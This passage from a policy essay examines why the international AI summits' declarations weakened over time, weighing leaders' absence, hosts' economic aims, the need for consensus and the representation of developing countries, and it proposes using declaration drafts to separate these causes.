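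Then the American member changed its priorities. In March 2025 the US standards agency, which houses the American institute, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. That December, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

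The testing has continued under the new names. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 the American centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had reached similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The centre therefore has agreements with more leading developers under Trump, who rejects global AI regulation, than it had under Biden.

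This is good evidence that technical work can continue without a leader's support for the summits. It is weaker evidence that the network works, because an American agency can test American models without sharing the results with Kenya or Japan. Velasco and colleagues also warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China might feel excluded and participate less.

### A meeting of the powerful or a meeting of all?

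Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) calls global agreement on governing AI a "non-starter" without American and Chinese support. This is right about the hardest promises, such as a pause in frontier development. Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse having that option, but only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify, which other governments could not arrange on their own.

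Summits can produce useful results without the backing of both the United States and China. Governments agreed at Seoul to work on risk thresholds without China's endorsement, and the safety report appeared without American backing. Support from both powers also doesn't guarantee a useful agreement. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which commits them to almost nothing on frontier AI.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier AI development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that "there isn't any forcing function to coordinate any global conversation". In other words, other countries have no way to make the two powers listen.

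A developer's home government can stop a model, which no AI summit has the power to do. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute.

But Leicht's argument fits governments better than companies, which want to sell their models abroad. The European Union can set conditions for its market whether or not Washington approves. Of the five American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the whole European code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies show they comply with a binding law. Small countries acting alone have much less of this influence.

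Leicht is also describing bargaining power, which does not determine who ought to have a say. If a model developed in California helps someone attack a hospital in Ghana, the Ghanaian government has a reasonable claim to be heard even if it cannot force anyone to listen.

India and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, make that claim on behalf of developing countries. In New Delhi, Guterres warned against letting a small group of countries or private interests decide the future of AI, IAPS reports. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

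The summits have since become more inclusive. About 165 of the UN's 193 members had not joined the Bletchley Declaration when governments agreed it, compared with just over 100 for the New Delhi declaration. These figures are not directly comparable with the 118, which counts countries missing from all seven initiatives. The UN's Global Dialogue is open to every member, so every government now has a forum in which to discuss AI, though many still lack influence over what it produces.

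When more governments attend, they also tend to spend less time discussing the dangers that led Britain to start the series and more on help with building AI capacity, which governments put first in the UN's consultation. That is a fair result if the purpose is to represent governments, but a poor one if it is to prevent a catastrophe that could also affect the countries asking for training and computers.

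Government representation has limits, since a Kenyan minister can attend while the Kenyan workers and researchers with the most to say cannot afford the trip. Alanoca and Okolo point out that the New Delhi summit, despite its openness, clashed with the start of Ramadan and the Lunar New Year. They also worry that visa rules and Geneva's high prices will keep people away in 2027.

Velasco and colleagues propose separating the two purposes. One track would deal with advanced AI and include 15 countries, among them the United States, China and India, along with the European Union and the leading companies. A second track would discuss public benefits with a much wider group. This would let a small group negotiate on dangerous models without abandoning the wider meeting, but it would also let that small group make decisions that affect everyone. The proposal would be easier to defend if the smaller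 group had to publish its drafts and answer objections from the larger one.

Others defend the summits even in their present form. Chatham House repeats some governance experts' view that an imperfect summit is better than none, but it expects more from small expert and regional meetings whose ideas governments could later adopt at larger ones. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that the series should continue while it has broad support, but that scientists should build consensus elsewhere.

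The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits support this defence, because without them there might be no safety report and fewer company frameworks. The Paris and New Delhi summits support it less. A weak summit still gives American and Chinese officials a reason to meet other governments and accept a common text, but it also takes up officials' time and can make governments look active when they are not. The defence holds only if a weak summit does not replace a better meeting.

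### Did the hosts weaken the texts?

If missing leaders made the texts weaker, the summits with more leaders should have produced stronger ones. So far the opposite has happened.

| Summit | Leaders attending in person | Size | Severe risks in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 2 | About 100 people | Warns of possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul | None, as leaders met online | 20 governments | Promises work on shared risk thresholds |
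| Paris | Several dozen | More than 1,000 people | No new commitment |
| New Delhi | About 20 | 600,000 recorded participants | Never mentions risk |

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that absence is the main problem. But it doesn't show that leaders' attendance makes the texts worse. The hosts, the subjects and American policy all changed at the same time, and many of the participants in New Delhi were members of the public visiting an exhibition.

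The hosts' own aims are a better explanation, at least for Paris. Csernatoni noticed in October 2024, a month before Trump won the presidential election, that France was already playing down safety in favour of economic growth. France therefore cannot have been responding to his policies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states had agreed at Seoul that defining risk thresholds was a next step. France instead organised its summit around five subjects, and safety was part of one of them.

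The American refusal to endorse the Paris statement did not weaken it either. Transformer obtained a draft the week before the summit and found the final text identical. The experts who called the statement empty were criticising wording written before Vance's speech.

Hosts have good reasons to emphasize AI's opportunities over its dangers. RUSI reports that in Paris, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president announced a €200 billion fund. India announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. A host can present such sums to voters as a success, whereas an agreement on testing models may upset the companies it wants to attract. These incentives can shift a summit's focus from safety to investment even when every invited government sends someone.

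The need for consensus has the same effect, because a host that wants as many countries as possible to endorse a declaration has to remove whatever might put a government off. Before publishing the New Delhi declaration, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries endorsing it, according to Common Dreams.

Unanimous agreement quickly becomes less likely as the number of governments grows. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of refusing to accept a particular passage, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 43% with 28 governments and 82% with 86. The 2% is invented, and real governments influence each other, but the calculation shows why a passage that survives a small meeting may not survive a large one.

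Hosts' choices also depend on what they expect the major powers to accept. RUSI argues that the Paris summit was partly about adapting to political realities after the American election. India planned its summit after Vance had said that the United States was not interested in AI safety, so its choice of subject may partly reflect his speech. A power can weaken a text by attending as well as by staying away. American officials took part in New Delhi, so they were in a position to object to the wording.

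### How to separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be the successive drafts of a declaration, with dates and each government's comments. If the host's first draft lacks a commitment on severe risks, the host's aims are the likely cause of the omission. If the commitment disappears after an American or Chinese objection, that government is responsible. If it disappears after many small objections, the need for consensus is the better explanation. None of these changes would depend on whether a president later attended the summit. The leaked Paris draft and the circulated New Delhi draft come too late in the drafting process to settle the matter, because both closely match the final texts.

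To find out whether leaders' attendance matters, researchers would need two meetings with similar subjects and members, only one of which the American and Chinese presidents attend. There may be a rough version of this comparison in 2027, when Switzerland holds its summit in June and Britain wants to make AI safety central to its G20 presidency. If Trump and Xi attend only the G20, and only the G20 text includes common testing standards, that would be some evidence that their presence helps.

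A comparison with the G20 would not be conclusive, because the G20 is much smaller than recent AI summits and its host cares more about this subject. Researchers could partly correct for this by checking whether the Swiss proposed similar standards in their first draft. If they did, and the same two governments rejected the standards when officials proposed them in June but accepted them when leaders did later in the year, the case for having presidents attend would be much stronger than it is now.
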